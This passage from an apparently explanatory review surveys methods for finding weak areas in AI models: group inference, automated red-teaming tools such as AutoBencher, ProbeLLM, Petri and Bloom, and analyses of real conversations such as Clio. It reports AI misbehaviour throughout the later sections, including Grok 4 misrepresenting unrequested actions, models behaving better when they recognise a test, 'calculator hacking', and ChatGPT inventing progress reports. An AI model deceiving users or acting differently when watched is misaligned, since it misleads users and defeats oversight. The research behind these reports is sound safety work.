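Each mistake therefore counts λ times. In the flattery example, with λ = 4, the 20 mistakes would count as much as the 80 correct comparisons, and agreement would no longer help predict the winner. With λ = 10, the mistakes would count as 200, so a new model could learn to reward disagreement instead. The right value of λ depends on how common the shortcut is, which a developer may not know.

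| Data | Ordinary training, worst group | JTT, worst group | Group DRO with known groups | Share of E from the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 9.4% |
| Sentence pairs | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 2.2% |
| Toxic comments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 7.8% |

On average over the four datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. But its overall accuracy was lower than the best method's on every dataset, by 4.2 points on average.

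### Inferring groups while training an assistant

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*. Besides the reward model, this training uses a critic, a network that estimates how much reward each response will earn. The researchers attached a small classifier to the critic's final layer to estimate the probability that a response belongs to each of two groups.

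The classifier and the assistant have opposite goals. The classifier tries to make the two groups' average returns as different as possible, where a return is the total reward for a response. The assistant learns to maximise:

average return − β × Var(R₁, R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the groups' average returns, and β (beta) sets how much weight the gap between them gets. For two groups, the variance is (R₁ − R₂)² / 4, so returns of 4 and 2 give a variance of 1, while 4 and 3.6 give 0.04. The two sides take turns updating, so the groups can change as the assistant improves. EIIL, by contrast, freezes both its reference model and its split.

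Training usually penalizes the assistant for moving too far from its original version. Zheng and colleagues also relax this penalty for responses that probably belong to the harder group, to give the assistant more room to improve on them.

Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, was trained on general dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. People then compared its answers with those from versions of the same model trained in other ways, without knowing which version wrote which answer. PPO is the standard reinforcement learning method, used here with a fixed penalty for straying from the starting model. DPO learns directly from preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. The table leaves out ties.

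| Opponent | Harmful requests, won / lost | Helpfulness, won / lost | Summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with fixed penalty | 38.7% / 25.8% | 28.5% / 10.8% | 37.1% / 20.2% |
| DPO | 30.5% / 26.5% | 30.3% / 13.2% | 32.1% / 22.3% |

The method's advantage over DPO on harmful requests is small. Its advantage over PPO on these requests seems to come mostly from the inferred groups. With GPT-4 as the judge, the full method won 40.4% of comparisons with PPO on harmful requests and lost 25.9%, but without the group training it won 31.1% and lost 30.1%. The method also kept its lead over PPO on harmful requests from a different dataset.

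These are average results, so they don't show whether the assistant became safer on its worst group of requests. Zheng and colleagues call the groups "simple" and "difficult", based on how quickly rewards rose during training. A request can be difficult for harmless reasons, such as needing a long calculation, so the assistant isn't necessarily unsafe on a low-return group. If the reward model scores flattery highly, flattering responses will get high returns and may end up in the "simple" group.

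### Recent work on language models

Penalizing the gap between groups can make the better group worse, because that also closes the gap. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this in safety training, in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*. They wrote each harmful request in several forms, some as multiple-choice questions that a program could grade reliably and others as open-ended jailbreaks that needed a less reliable LLM grader. They measured the share of requests for which the model answered every form safely.

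Ordinary reinforcement learning brought Qwen-2.5-14B to 71.2% on this measure. Adding a variance penalty like the one in the 2023 method lowered the score to 35.4%. Wang and colleagues then treated the multiple-choice results as a fixed target and penalised only the open-ended forms for differing from it, which raised the score to 84.6%. On new forms of request, this method scored 60.8%, compared with 13.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

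GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, answered 85.1% of the new prompts safely but handled every form of a request safely in only 26.5% of cases. However, Wang and colleagues knew the groups in advance because they had written the different forms.

Other recent methods also need someone to name the problem first. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) trains a reward model whose score is meant not to depend on listed shortcuts, such as length, tone and sycophancy. A simple rule or an LLM grader measures each shortcut, and the training penalty includes the squared correlation between that measure and the reward. In the flattery example, this would discourage the reward model from relying on agreement, with no need to infer a split, but only because the developer already suspected that agreement was a shortcut.

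Some new work still infers groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups maths problems by how often the model currently solves them and gives the hard groups more weight. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. This result concerns capability rather than alignment, and groups defined only by difficulty lack coherence. For classifiers, *ProME* (2026) infers two environments by measuring how strongly each example resembles others with the same label, then splitting the examples at the median. Like EIIL, it assumes that the model learns the shortcut first.

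### When the data can't identify the right rule

All these methods for inferring groups rest on an assumption about which rule is the shortcut. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that, in general, pooled inputs and labels can't settle this. Their counterexample uses two features and a label, and it fits the flattery case well. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, and in each one exactly one answer is accurate and exactly one agrees with the user:

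| The winning answer | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Accurate and agrees with the user | 6,375 |
| Accurate but disagrees | 1,125 |
| Inaccurate but agrees | 2,125 |
| Inaccurate and disagrees | 375 |

Half of the comparisons come from January and half from February, but nobody recorded the dates. In one possible history, accuracy is the stable rule. The accurate answer won 75% of the time in both months, while the agreeing answer won 80% of the time in January and 90% in February. In another, agreement is the stable rule. The agreeing answer won 85% of the time in both months, while the accurate answer won 80% of the time in January and 70% in February. Both histories produce the same table, so an algorithm given only the table can't identify the stable rule correctly in both.

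Lin and colleagues tested this by swapping the roles of colour and shape in the coloured digits, so that colour determined the label and shape was the shortcut. EIIL scored 67.2% on the original version but 17.8% on the reversed one, where ordinary training scored 80.1%. EIIL had treated the more predictive feature as the shortcut, but in the reversed data that feature was colour, which the model should have used.

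Extra information, such as the month, can resolve the ambiguity if it meets two conditions. If Z is the extra information and ρ(Z) (rho) is any split based on it, the conditions are:

- H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every split. Here H is the uncertainty that remains about the label Y, and X_v is the set of features that belong in the rule. Knowing the group must add nothing once the model has these features.
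- H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C for at least one split, for each shortcut X_s and some positive number C. At least one split has to expose each shortcut.

EIIL breaks the first condition because it uses the labels to form its groups. A program with access to the labels can make any imperfect rule look unstable, including the right one. Dates or locations may meet both conditions, but a satisfaction score that people gave after choosing an answer would not, because it depends on the choice. On photographs of faces where the shortcut was gender, ZIN scored 47.6% on the worst group with one extra attribute, the same as ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven.

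The outcome also depends on the mistakes the reference model makes. When Creager and colleagues reduced the random label errors in the coloured digits to below 10%, the ordinary model learned shape instead of colour, and EIIL failed. A reference model that makes no mistakes gives the program almost no information for inferring groups. If people had preferred the agreeing answer in all 100 comparisons, there would be no second group to find. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a method that corrected the background shortcut in Waterbirds even when the background perfectly predicted the label. The method penalises the model's reliance on a particular concept, which a person or an AI agent must identify first.

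Another problem arises when the data contain more than one shortcut. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) proves that splitting the data by the reference model's mistakes can expose the stronger of two shortcuts and hide the weaker one. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the original 100 comparisons, regardless of whether the agreeing answer wins. It then wins 56 of the 80 comparisons in one group and 14 of the 20 in the other, which is 70% of each. Length looks like a stable rule, so the new reward model can stop rewarding agreement and still reward length.

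### Groups that no short description fits

An inferred group can overrepresent the examples on which a model does worst and still be too mixed for a person to see what they have in common. In the sentence-pair data, only 2.2% of JTT's error set came from the worst group, in which the second sentence contained a negation but neither followed from the first nor contradicted it. That group made up 1.0% of the training data, so it was about twice as common in the error set. A person reading 100 examples from the error set would find about two from the worst group and be unlikely to notice the pattern.

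But training doesn't need a description. JTT still raised accuracy on that group by 4.7 points. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues replaced every example in the error set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The result depended on how many examples came from each group, not on which ones. GEORGE similarly raised worst-group accuracy on celebrity photographs from 40.3% to 53.7%, even though only 14% of the images in its closest cluster to "blond men" were of blond men.

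The reply is convincing as long as the developer can tell whether the training worked. When Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 62.5%, below that of ordinary training. They needed only about 119 validation photographs with group labels to avoid this, but someone had to know which groups to label. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) presents a method that does not need these labels. It trains two classifiers on separate halves of the data, makes each one imitate the other's confident mistakes, and uses those mistakes both to choose the settings and to form the groups. The paper reports results as good as those from human group labels, though the method still assumes that the mistakes come from a shortcut. A developer whose assistant flatters its users could use such groups to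 reduce the flattery in training, but would still need a description of the groups to write new test prompts or warn users.

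## Generating new prompts to search for weak areas

The methods described so far mostly work on existing data, so they can't find weaknesses that the data doesn't cover. If none of 10,000 test requests is in Chinese, no way of grouping them will show that the assistant fails in Chinese. Even EvalTree's tree of skills covers only the skills its test items require. Rare kinds of request are the most likely to be missing. A kind that makes up 1 in 100,000 requests in real use has about a 90% chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000, yet an assistant that answers 100 million requests will receive it about 1,000 times.

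In a search, a language model called the proposer writes new prompts, a program labels the tested model's responses, and the results guide the proposer's next prompts. This is a form of automated red-teaming, where red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Many red-teaming methods look for single prompts that cause failures, but the ones closest to slice discovery look for a description that covers many prompts.

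### AutoBencher's search over harmful topics

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, search over descriptions such as "execution details of cryptocurrency scams". Their safety test looks for the description c that solves this problem:

maximise ASR(D_c, M) = 1 − (average refusal rate of the models M on the prompts D_c), subject to HARM(c) = 1

D_c is the set of prompts written for topic c. ASR is the attack success rate, the share of prompts that the models fail to decline. HARM(c) is 1 if the topic is on a list of harmful topics and 0 otherwise. Without this constraint, the search could reach an ASR of 100% with harmless prompts, such as requests for soup recipes, which no model should decline.

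Each round has four steps:

1. GPT-4 Turbo reads the descriptions tried so far, with the tested model's refusal rate on each, and proposes ten more.
2. The researchers remove any descriptions that aren't harmful.
3. GPT-4 Turbo writes ten prompts for each remaining description.
4. The tested model responds, and the program adds its refusal rates to the record.

Ten rounds produce up to 100 descriptions and 1,000 prompts. The evidence that the record helps comes from AutoBencher's tests of knowledge. On history questions, the best model got 44% wrong when the proposer was given the record, 26% wrong when it wasn't, and 10% wrong on questions written by people.

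In the safety test, ten models from 2023 and 2024 failed to decline an average of 38% of AutoBencher's prompts, compared with 28% for HarmBench and 8% for XSTest, two existing sets of test prompts. Li and colleagues report this as a 20% improvement, which is the difference in percentage points between 38% and the average of the other two. The 10-point lead over HarmBench alone is the fairer comparison, because XSTest was designed mainly to detect needless refusals. An attack that modified each HarmBench prompt separately reached 45% but produced no descriptions of weak areas.

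Crowdworkers labelled 98.4% of the generated prompts as harmful, but not every failure looks serious. One failure was GPT-4o mini's answer to a prompt about a well-known cryptocurrency scam. The answer counted as unsafe, but it listed scarcity, social proof, urgency, fear of missing out and authority, all of which appear in ordinary marketing courses. A grader that judged the answer's content might have rated it safe.

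AutoBencher's list of harmful topics came from the taxonomies of existing safety datasets, so the method can find that models are unexpectedly weak on one kind of fraud, but not a kind of harm that the list leaves out. Testing for flattery or deception would need a different constraint and failure label, since a refusal rate doesn't measure either.

### Categories of ordinary requests

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looks for categories of ordinary requests that lead a model to break a rule about its behaviour. It uses 12 rules, such as "The assistant should not be sexist". Each category is a short list of attributes, for example that the request is in Chinese and asks about family roles.

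One language model generates categories and another writes requests that fit them. The researchers trained both on public collections of real requests, so that the requests would resemble what people actually type. A reward model then scores how badly each response breaks the rule, and the category's score is the average:

R(c) = (1/k) Σᵢ r(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here k is the number of requests sampled from category c, and r is the score for request xᵢ and response yᵢ. A filter gives a very low score to requests that openly ask for the bad behaviour.

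The researchers tried two search methods. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the category generator to produce high-scoring categories. The second keeps a pool of the requests with the worst responses and asks a language model what they have in common. The method then tests new requests from that category, along with requests that fit only some of its attributes, to help isolate which attributes matter. On seven models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, both methods found higher-scoring categories than random sampling did with the same number of requests. The second tended to find them faster, especially when the number of requests was small.

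The categories are specific and easy to read. Claude Sonnet 4 often answered with sexist stereotypes when users asked for funny names for women's courses. Llama 3.1 8B often predicted that AI would rule humanity when users asked in Chinese for a timeline of technology over hundreds or thousands of years. Rahn and colleagues report that such content was far more likely when a request about future technology was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

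These results are the closest so far to coherent slices of alignment failure, but the score is an average and doesn't measure how often the model fails. Three responses that score 9, 0 and 0 have the same average as three that each score 3. The scores also depend on the reward model's judgement. The rule in the Llama example forbids threatening humanity or advocating AI supremacy, but a prediction that AI will take over doesn't necessarily do either.

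### Finding where a weakness stops

ProbeLLM works in the opposite order, writing individual questions first and grouping the failures afterwards. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, start from questions in an existing test and build on them in two ways. In "Macro" mode, a language model writes a question on a topic unlike those already covered. In "Micro" mode, it changes a detail of an earlier question. The questions form a tree for each mode, and the program decides where to add the next one by comparing scores:

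UCB(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β√(ln N(u) / N(v))

N(v) is the number of new questions that have grown from question v, and E(v) is how many of them the tested model got wrong. N(u) is the same count for u, the question one level above v. The first term favours questions that have led to many failures, the second favours questions the program has rarely tried, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

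Suppose β is 1 and 20 questions have grown from u. Of these, 12 grew from A, with six failures, and four grew from B, with one failure. A scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and B scores 0.25 + 0.87 = 1.12, so the program tries B despite its lower failure rate. If the model gets the next question right, B's score falls to 0.98 and the program returns to A.

The question writer can search the web and run Python code to work out the correct answer. GPT-5.2 then compares the tested model's answer with it. When people checked samples, they agreed with all of GPT-5.2's verdicts but found that only 93.6% of the reference answers were correct. A wrong reference answer can cause a correct response to be marked as an error. If about 6% of reference answers are wrong, they could account for up to a fifth of the errors recorded for a model with a 30% error rate.

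To group the failures, GPT-5.2 describes each mistake, and the program embeds the question and description together. Two questions on different subjects can then lie close together if the model made the same mistake on both. The HDBSCAN clustering algorithm finds dense groups and leaves out isolated failures as noise.

A language model then describes each group from a few typical failures and some at its edge. The program pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model got right. Suppose the tested model miscalculates doses when a child's weight is in pounds but not when it is in kilograms. From the failures alone, the language model might describe the group as "calculating doses for children", but the pairs would help it identify the units as the problem. TextDiff and D5 also compare failures with successes, but these close matches make it easier to see where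 the weakness stops.

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models on questions built from five datasets, which cover general knowledge, language understanding, basic programming, common sense and popular misconceptions. Each model faced 100 new questions per dataset. The team also compared ProbeLLM with two earlier methods, using Llama 3.1 8B as the tested model and GPT-5.2 as the question writer:

| Method | Error rate across the five datasets | Failures left out of every group |
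|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect, which searches for weaknesses | 38% to 67% | 60.9% |
| PAIR, which rewrites prompts to cause failures | 35% to 46% | 77.2% |
| ProbeLLM | 71% to 90% | 37.0% |

ProbeLLM's groups were also more specific. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures on the original datasets formed two groups averaging 114 questions, while its failures on ProbeLLM's questions formed 11 groups averaging about 14. But half of the failures ProbeLLM found in this model belonged to no group.

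Because ProbeLLM clusters only the failures, a group may be large only because the program generated many questions of that kind. The nearby successes improve the description, but they don't give a failure rate. To estimate that rate, a developer would have to write more questions that fit the description and count the errors.

All these tests use questions with known answers, and Huang and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work. The method might extend to lying if the labels came from MASK, which compares a model's answers under neutral prompts with its answers under pressure. It would be harder to apply to advice, which usually has no single reference answer.

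### Responses that a reward model scores wrongly

A search can also generate responses instead of prompts, which is useful for testing a reward model. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) look for responses that are clearly good or clearly bad but get the wrong score.

To find good responses that the reward model scores low, the researchers start with a language model trained to give good responses. At each step, the search takes that model's five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and chooses among them using the reward model's score for the text so far, aiming for a low score while keeping the text fluent. To find bad responses that score high, the researchers train a second language model on reversed preferences and steer it towards high scores. Neither search needs a list of suspected flaws, such as a bias towards long answers.

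They tested reward models based on Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, on two sets of preference data about harmlessness. Their method found wrongly scored good responses more often than either random edits or prompting a language model to vary named attributes. It had no clear advantage for bad responses. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged whether the responses still belonged to the intended class.

Some of the discovered failures are debatable. In one, the reward model gave −3.6 to a refusal to suggest a shampoo prank and 0.7 to an answer that recommended dirt or cat litter. The refusal is less harmful, but it rambles and has many spelling mistakes, so a person could reasonably dislike it too.

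The researchers then added corrected examples, based on 5% of the original comparisons, and retrained the reward model. On average, it became less sensitive to superficial changes in style. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Pathmanathan and Huang note that the method finds examples of failures but not the reasons for them, so a developer would still have to group and describe the failures.

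### What Petri and Bloom return

Developers now use AI agents to test other models in long conversations. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. A person writes a "seed instruction" describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user, simulates any software the tested model can use, and adapts to that model's responses. A judge model scores the transcript. Petri's developers ran the first version on 14 models with 111 seed instructions and reported that it elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse.

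Petri returns transcripts and scores but doesn't group them into slices. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each worked through 181 seed instructions, producing 362 transcripts for each tested model. The main results are averages on measures such as deception of users. Grok 4 scored unusually high on that measure, but people had to read the transcripts to find the pattern behind the score. The model often took actions nobody had requested, then misrepresented them when questioned.

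*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to slice discovery. It starts with a behaviour that a researcher has described, such as going along with a user's delusions. One model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, another acts them out with the tested model, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The "elicitation rate" is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores.

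Another model reads the scores and summaries and writes a report that includes a breakdown by scenario. This breakdown could point to error slices, because when Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, some consistently produced the behaviour and others consistently failed to. But it is one language model's account of what the successful scenarios had in common. The team checked the report's diversity ratings and its overall verdicts on a model. These checks don't show whether a described group of scenarios would produce the same failures again.

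Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops AI evaluations, and Petri's third version includes Bloom. A developer can use Petri to notice a behaviour and Bloom to measure it. To get slices, the developer would still have to label the transcripts, group them and test the groups.

### The proposer's influence on what a search finds

A search can find only the kinds of failure that its proposer tests for. In one of Bloom's experiments, several models each wrote political questions to test for bias. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's. In another experiment, the researchers instructed a model to become increasingly peppy during a conversation. This model scored about six points higher than an ordinary one when other models conducted the test, but only about one point higher when GPT-5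 did.

The proposer's instructions also affect what a search finds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) classifies automated methods partly by the guidance they give about which harms to look for. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) tested giving the prompt writer a persona. With expert red-teamer personas, 16% of prompts succeeded, a rate about 45% higher than the baseline method's. Personas of ordinary users succeeded less often than the baseline but produced more varied prompts. A developer who chose a persona by success rate alone would pick the experts and might miss questions that ordinary users, such as worried parents, would ask.

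The choice of proposer can also change the measured failure rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error rate of 31% and six groups of failures when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ProbeLLM's questions, compared with 56% and 11 groups when Llama 3.3 70B wrote them. Huang and colleagues emphasise that ProbeLLM found substantial weaknesses with either proposer. But Llama is weaker than Claude, so some of the extra errors may come from faulty questions. AutoBencher's safety results were steadier, at about 39% with either GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 3.1 405B as the proposer, though the two may have found different categories.

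### Artificial prompts and inflated rates

The search rewards prompts that cause failures, so it can drift towards prompts that no user would write. Rahn and colleagues reduce this problem by optimising only the categories and leaving the model that writes the requests unchanged.

Long simulated conversations can also look like tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. For the second version of Petri, Anthropic rewrote unrealistic seed instructions and added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. These changes led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. They also made several models less likely to take drastic action on their own. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers concluded that some models had overlooked the opportunity to misbehave because it now appeared later and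 among mundane details. Dish, an add-on to the third version, can run tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that the model has in real use.

Even when the prompts are realistic, the overall failure rate on a searched set isn't an estimate of the rate in use, because the search can over-represent categories where the assistant often fails. Suppose half of the prompts in a search come from a category where the assistant fails 60% of the time, and it fails on 2% of the others. The overall failure rate is 31%. If that category makes up 0.1% of real requests, the rate in use is about 2.06%. Anthropic similarly warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on a largely arbitrary mix of seed instructions and are mainly useful for comparing models.

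The measured failure rate for the worst category can also be too high, because the search picks the category that looks worst. Suppose a model fails on exactly 30% of prompts in each of 100 categories, and the search tries ten prompts from each. There is about a 65% chance that at least one category will have a measured failure rate of 70% or more. AutoBencher's general procedure removes this source of error by writing a new, larger set of prompts for the chosen description. But the new prompts still come from the same proposer. If it writes every dosage question in complete sentences with the child's exact weight, the failure rate may be quite different for parents who type a few words and leave the weight out.

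## Finding weak areas in real conversations

Real conversations contain requests that a proposer would not think to write, including hurried, misspelled and incomplete ones. In a random sample, each kind of request appears about as often as it does in actual use, so the sample's failure rate estimates the failure rate in use. A developer who clusters such a sample can look for weak areas without first guessing where they are. Much of the published work comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can search the conversations people have with their models.

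### Models that recognise tests

Real conversations are also useful because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each one came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests were often recognisable from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

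A model that can recognise a test when asked might not consider it unprompted, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested. These appeared in 26.8% of cases in tests for scheming (covert action against the developer's wishes) and in 0.018% of real conversations. A monitoring model then rated how much this awareness had influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, from 0 to 4. The average was 1.14 in the scheming tests and 0.0006 in real conversations.

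These ratings come from one model judging another's reasoning, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that removed awareness of being tested and changed nothing else. Anthropic's revision of Petri didn't isolate the effect either, because it changed more than the realism of the tests. But OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which is reason enough to check any slice found with artificial prompts against real use.

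### How Clio checks a safety classifier

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in conversations with Claude without having people read them all. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it, the process has four main steps:

1. A language model answers a set question about each conversation in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other private details. The question might be what the user is asking for overall.
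2. The program computes an embedding of each answer and groups the answers with k-means.
3. Another model reads 50 summaries from each cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a name and description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.
4. The program arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with broad topics and move down to narrow ones.

At 2024 prices, the team estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost about 49 dollars.

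Anthropic used Clio to look for mistakes by the safety classifiers that monitor Claude's conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each of 500,000 conversations, randomly sampled from two weeks in October and November 2024, a "concern score" from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (such as an explicit threat of violence). For each cluster, the team compared the average concern score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

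The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 across clusters, so differences in one account for about half of the variation in the other. The correlation would have been the same if the classifiers had flagged half as many conversations in every cluster, so it doesn't show that they flagged the right number. The clusters where the two measures disagree are more useful.

Clusters with many flags but low concern scores are possible false alarms. They included requests for help with résumés and job applications, which may have been flagged because they contain the kind of personal details that also appear in attempts to track someone. The classifiers also flagged harmless programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of Dungeons and Dragons characters and creatures.

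Clusters with high concern scores but few flags may contain conversations that the classifiers should have flagged. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, which Anthropic's rules prohibited. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Some of the other 69% of role-play conversations may have been acceptable rather than missed.

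Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the truth for this comparison. They had some reason to, because the scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on 200 conversations. But when the score is wrong and the classifiers are right, the cluster looks just like one where the classifiers are wrong. Mistakes shared by the score and the classifiers are harder to notice. If Claude had also mistaken fantasy combat for real violence, the Dungeons and Dragons cluster would have had a high concern score and many flags, so nobody would have had a reason to inspect it.

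The clusters are slices of a classifier's errors and don't show where Claude behaved badly. The concern score covers the whole conversation, so a dangerous request could score 5 even if Claude refused it. To search for Claude's own failures, a developer could keep the clusters but change the grading question, for example to whether the assistant gave unsafe advice. The answers would serve as failure labels, though they would be subject to the grader errors discussed earlier.

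Clio can also group conversations by what the assistant did, because the question in the first step determines which conversations end up close together. Flattering replies on many subjects could then form one cluster.

Clio also found a problem that was visible only across many accounts. The accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. This was misuse by people, not a failure of Claude's alignment, but a grader that read one conversation at a time would have missed it.

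### Hallucination rates by topic

Outside researchers can search public collections of conversations. For *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models from April to August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions, removed unsafe ones, and clustered the rest by the first question. They dropped clusters about stories and code, where errors are hard to judge objectively.

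That left 24 topics, from which the team sampled 400 conversations in proportion to each topic's size. People checked all 800 answers and found hallucinations in 31.4%. The rate was highest for maths problems and for questions about dates and times, at 60% each. It was zero in six topics, including jokes and greetings.

The paper doesn't give the number of conversations in each topic, though the average is about 17. Some percentages imply a minimum number of labelled items. For example, the 17.07% rate for professional emails requires at least 41, but a rate of 60% requires only five. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the two extremes at several possible sizes.

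| Labelled items in the topic | True rate if 60% had hallucinations | True rate if none did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% to 95% | 0% to 52% |
| 10 | 26% to 88% | 0% to 31% |
| 15 | 32% to 84% | 0% to 22% |
| 20 | 36% to 81% | 0% to 17% |

With five items per topic, the true rate for the topics with the highest and lowest rates could still be the overall 31.4%. With 15 or more, both would be distinguishable from 31.4%, at least before correcting for picking the extremes out of 24 topics. The intervals also assume a random sample, but the team chose the conversations closest to the centre of each cluster. The rates therefore describe typical questions on a topic and could be quite different for unusual ones.

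Not all the topics are coherent. One is called "Cooking, Recipes & Dangerous Content", and its keywords include "pizza", "cake", "bomb" and "meth". These requests probably ended up together because they are all about how to make something. The topic's hallucination rate of about 18% is an average over recipe requests and requests for dangerous instructions, two kinds of request that a safety team would want to separate.

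The study counts any answer that is false, contradicts itself or doesn't fit the request as a hallucination, so a hallucination isn't necessarily dishonest. A wrong answer to a maths problem is a lie only if the model had the right answer and asserted something else. The keywords for the dates topic include "today", "yesterday" and "current", and a model without a clock can only guess the answers to such questions or say that it doesn't know.

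About a third of the hallucinations were answers that didn't fit the request. In one, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead. The annotators applied their definition correctly, but this response was safer than giving instructions. A search for unsafe behaviour using these labels would count it as a failure.

The labels are uncertain. All three annotators checked 200 of the conversations, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One person labelled the other 200. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna 13B, a small 2023 model, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

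### Misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations

Williams and colleagues use real conversations to test a model before release. They take a recent conversation with an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response. A grader then checks the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The new model gets the kind of request it will receive in use, with few clues that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of transcripts made this way as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations.

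Several of the 20 categories are closer to dishonesty than hallucination is. "Fabricated facts", for example, means that a model presents information as true when its own reasoning indicates otherwise. The grader can read that reasoning, which gives it evidence about what the model believed. This works only if the written reasoning reveals the model's intentions.

For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its final predictions before looking at results from real use. The predictions varied widely in quality, as these examples show:

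| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in use | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Across all 20 categories, the method was no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change. But it was more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, such as how the tools behaved.

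"Calculator hacking" was the only significant new misbehaviour the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. A model used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had carried out a search. This first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team later showed that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. The paper doesn't describe any clustering in that audit. The result is also limited evidence that the audit would catch other misbehaviours, because it covers a single, fairly common behaviour that the team found in retrospect.

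The 20 rates are broken down by kind of misbehaviour rather than kind of request, so they don't show whether calculator hacking is concentrated in one group of requests, such as currency conversions. A developer could check by clustering the requests that call for a calculation and comparing the rate of calculator hacking in each cluster.

Clustering has a clearer role in OpenAI's other method, described in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026). Language models look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and cluster the problems they find into themes. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

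In one case, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. In another, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where it was centred. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources, confidently described a different earthquake, and stuck to its answer when the user objected.

The judges found these problems by reading individual conversations, and clustering came afterwards. It did recover known differences between models, such as GPT-5's tone being less colloquial than GPT-4o's. But Sheahan doesn't report how often ChatGPT failed on particular kinds of request, so the themes can't yet be called error slices.

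### Failures that users like

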